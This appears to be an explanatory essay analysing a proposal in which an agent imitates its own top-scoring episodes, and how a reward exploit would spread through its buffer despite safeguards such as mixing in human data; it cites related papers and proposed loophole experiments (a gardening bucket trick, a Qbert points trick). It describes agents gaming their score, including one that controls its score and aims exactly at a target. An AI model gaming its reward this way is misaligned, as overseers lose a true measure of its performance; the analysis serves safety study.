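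Marks replied that if the agent remembers 10,000 episodes and aims for the top 5%, the exploit is one of 500 selected episodes. A policy that always used it would predict the other 499 very badly, so training would penalize it. The program also computes the percentile from the stored returns, so the network's estimate of the distribution doesn't affect the target. One extra episode moves the 95th percentile by at most one place in the ranking. The commenter's worry is more serious for systems that learn their own targets, such as those that use expectile regression, which is sensitive to outliers.

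Marks therefore has the better argument about the first step, at least for a network that fits its data well. But the number of exploits then grows exponentially. Suppose the agent retrains after every episode and reproduces the top 5% exactly. With one exploit in the buffer, it takes 500 episodes on average to produce a second, and then 250 more to produce a third. These waits add up to about 2,200 episodes before the agent uses the exploit a tenth of the time, and about 3,400 before it uses it all the time. So there is time to intervene if someone looks at the highest-scoring episodes early, when there are only a few exploits.

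A request for exactly the 95th percentile would omit the exploit, because it scored far above the target. The commenter also objected to this, arguing that an agent that had seized full control of its score could throw points away until it landed exactly on the target, which would make the exploit the most reliable way to comply. Marks answered that the agent only imitates past episodes that got the return and doesn't look for the surest way to get it. That is correct for one round, but over many rounds in an environment with some luck, imitating successes increasingly favors whatever hits the target most reliably. If an episode where the agent used the exploit and landed on the target ever occurred by chance, repeated training would tend to make such episodes more common.

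### Keeping some human data

As a safeguard, Marks suggests always taking a fixed proportion of the data, such as 50%, from the original human recordings. In the example, this wouldn't slow the exploit down, because the request filters out nearly all of the human episodes. The buffer still holds 10,000 episodes, the top 5% is still 500 of them, and the exploit is still one of those 500.

Human data help only by pushing the agent's own episodes out of the buffer sooner. While an exploit stays in the buffer, each new episode has a 1 in 500 chance of copying it. With no human data, the exploit stays for 10,000 episodes and is copied 20 times on average. With half human data, it stays for 5,000 and is copied 10 times. It dies out only if it is copied less than once on average, which requires a human share above 95%, or above 1 − q in general.

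The same limit applies to the cap on behavior that demonstrators sometimes show. Suppose half the data are human, and each round the other half is replaced with new episodes from the agent, conditioned on the top 5% of returns. The cap after three rounds is about 2,100, compared with 8,000 without human data, and it keeps growing. If 97.5% of the data are human, the cap settles at 39, but an operator could get the same cap without any practice by requesting the top 2.6% of the original recordings. When the human share is large enough to limit the agent, practice therefore adds little except new behavior, which the cap doesn't cover.

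Research on generative models that train on their own output supports the same conclusion. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a loop in which a user picks one of K outputs, favoring high reward, and the next model trains on the picks. One round can make an output at most K times as likely. Without real data, the process converges to the highest-reward outputs that the first model could produce, and the outputs lose diversity. Mixing in real data can keep the model within a bounded KL divergence of its starting distribution while the reward still improves.

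Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend this to users who disagree with one another. They prove that if the share of reference data is greater than 1 − 1/K, the process converges and small changes in the reward have only small effects on the result. For K = 20 that share is 95%, the same as for a top share of 5%. They do not prove that a smaller share must fail. Their reference data are also added after the selection, so the model keeps producing ordinary human output. Marks's safeguard would be stronger if the agent similarly copied a random human episode a fixed fraction of the time, but the agent would then score lower.

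Nobody appears to have published the experiments that Marks proposed. One would train an agent on human play in small grid worlds with known loopholes, such as a gardening task in which the agent can put a bucket on its head and see every tomato as watered. It would measure how long the agent takes to find the loophole during practice, and whether the agent adopts it gradually or all at once. Another would check whether the agent discovers a known trick for unlimited points in the Atari game Qbert. A commenter suggested planting exploits in NetHack, a dungeon game then still far from solved, with human games as a natural starting point. Running any of these experiments with both a top-share target and an exact percentile would test whether the exact percentile keeps exploits out or only delays them.
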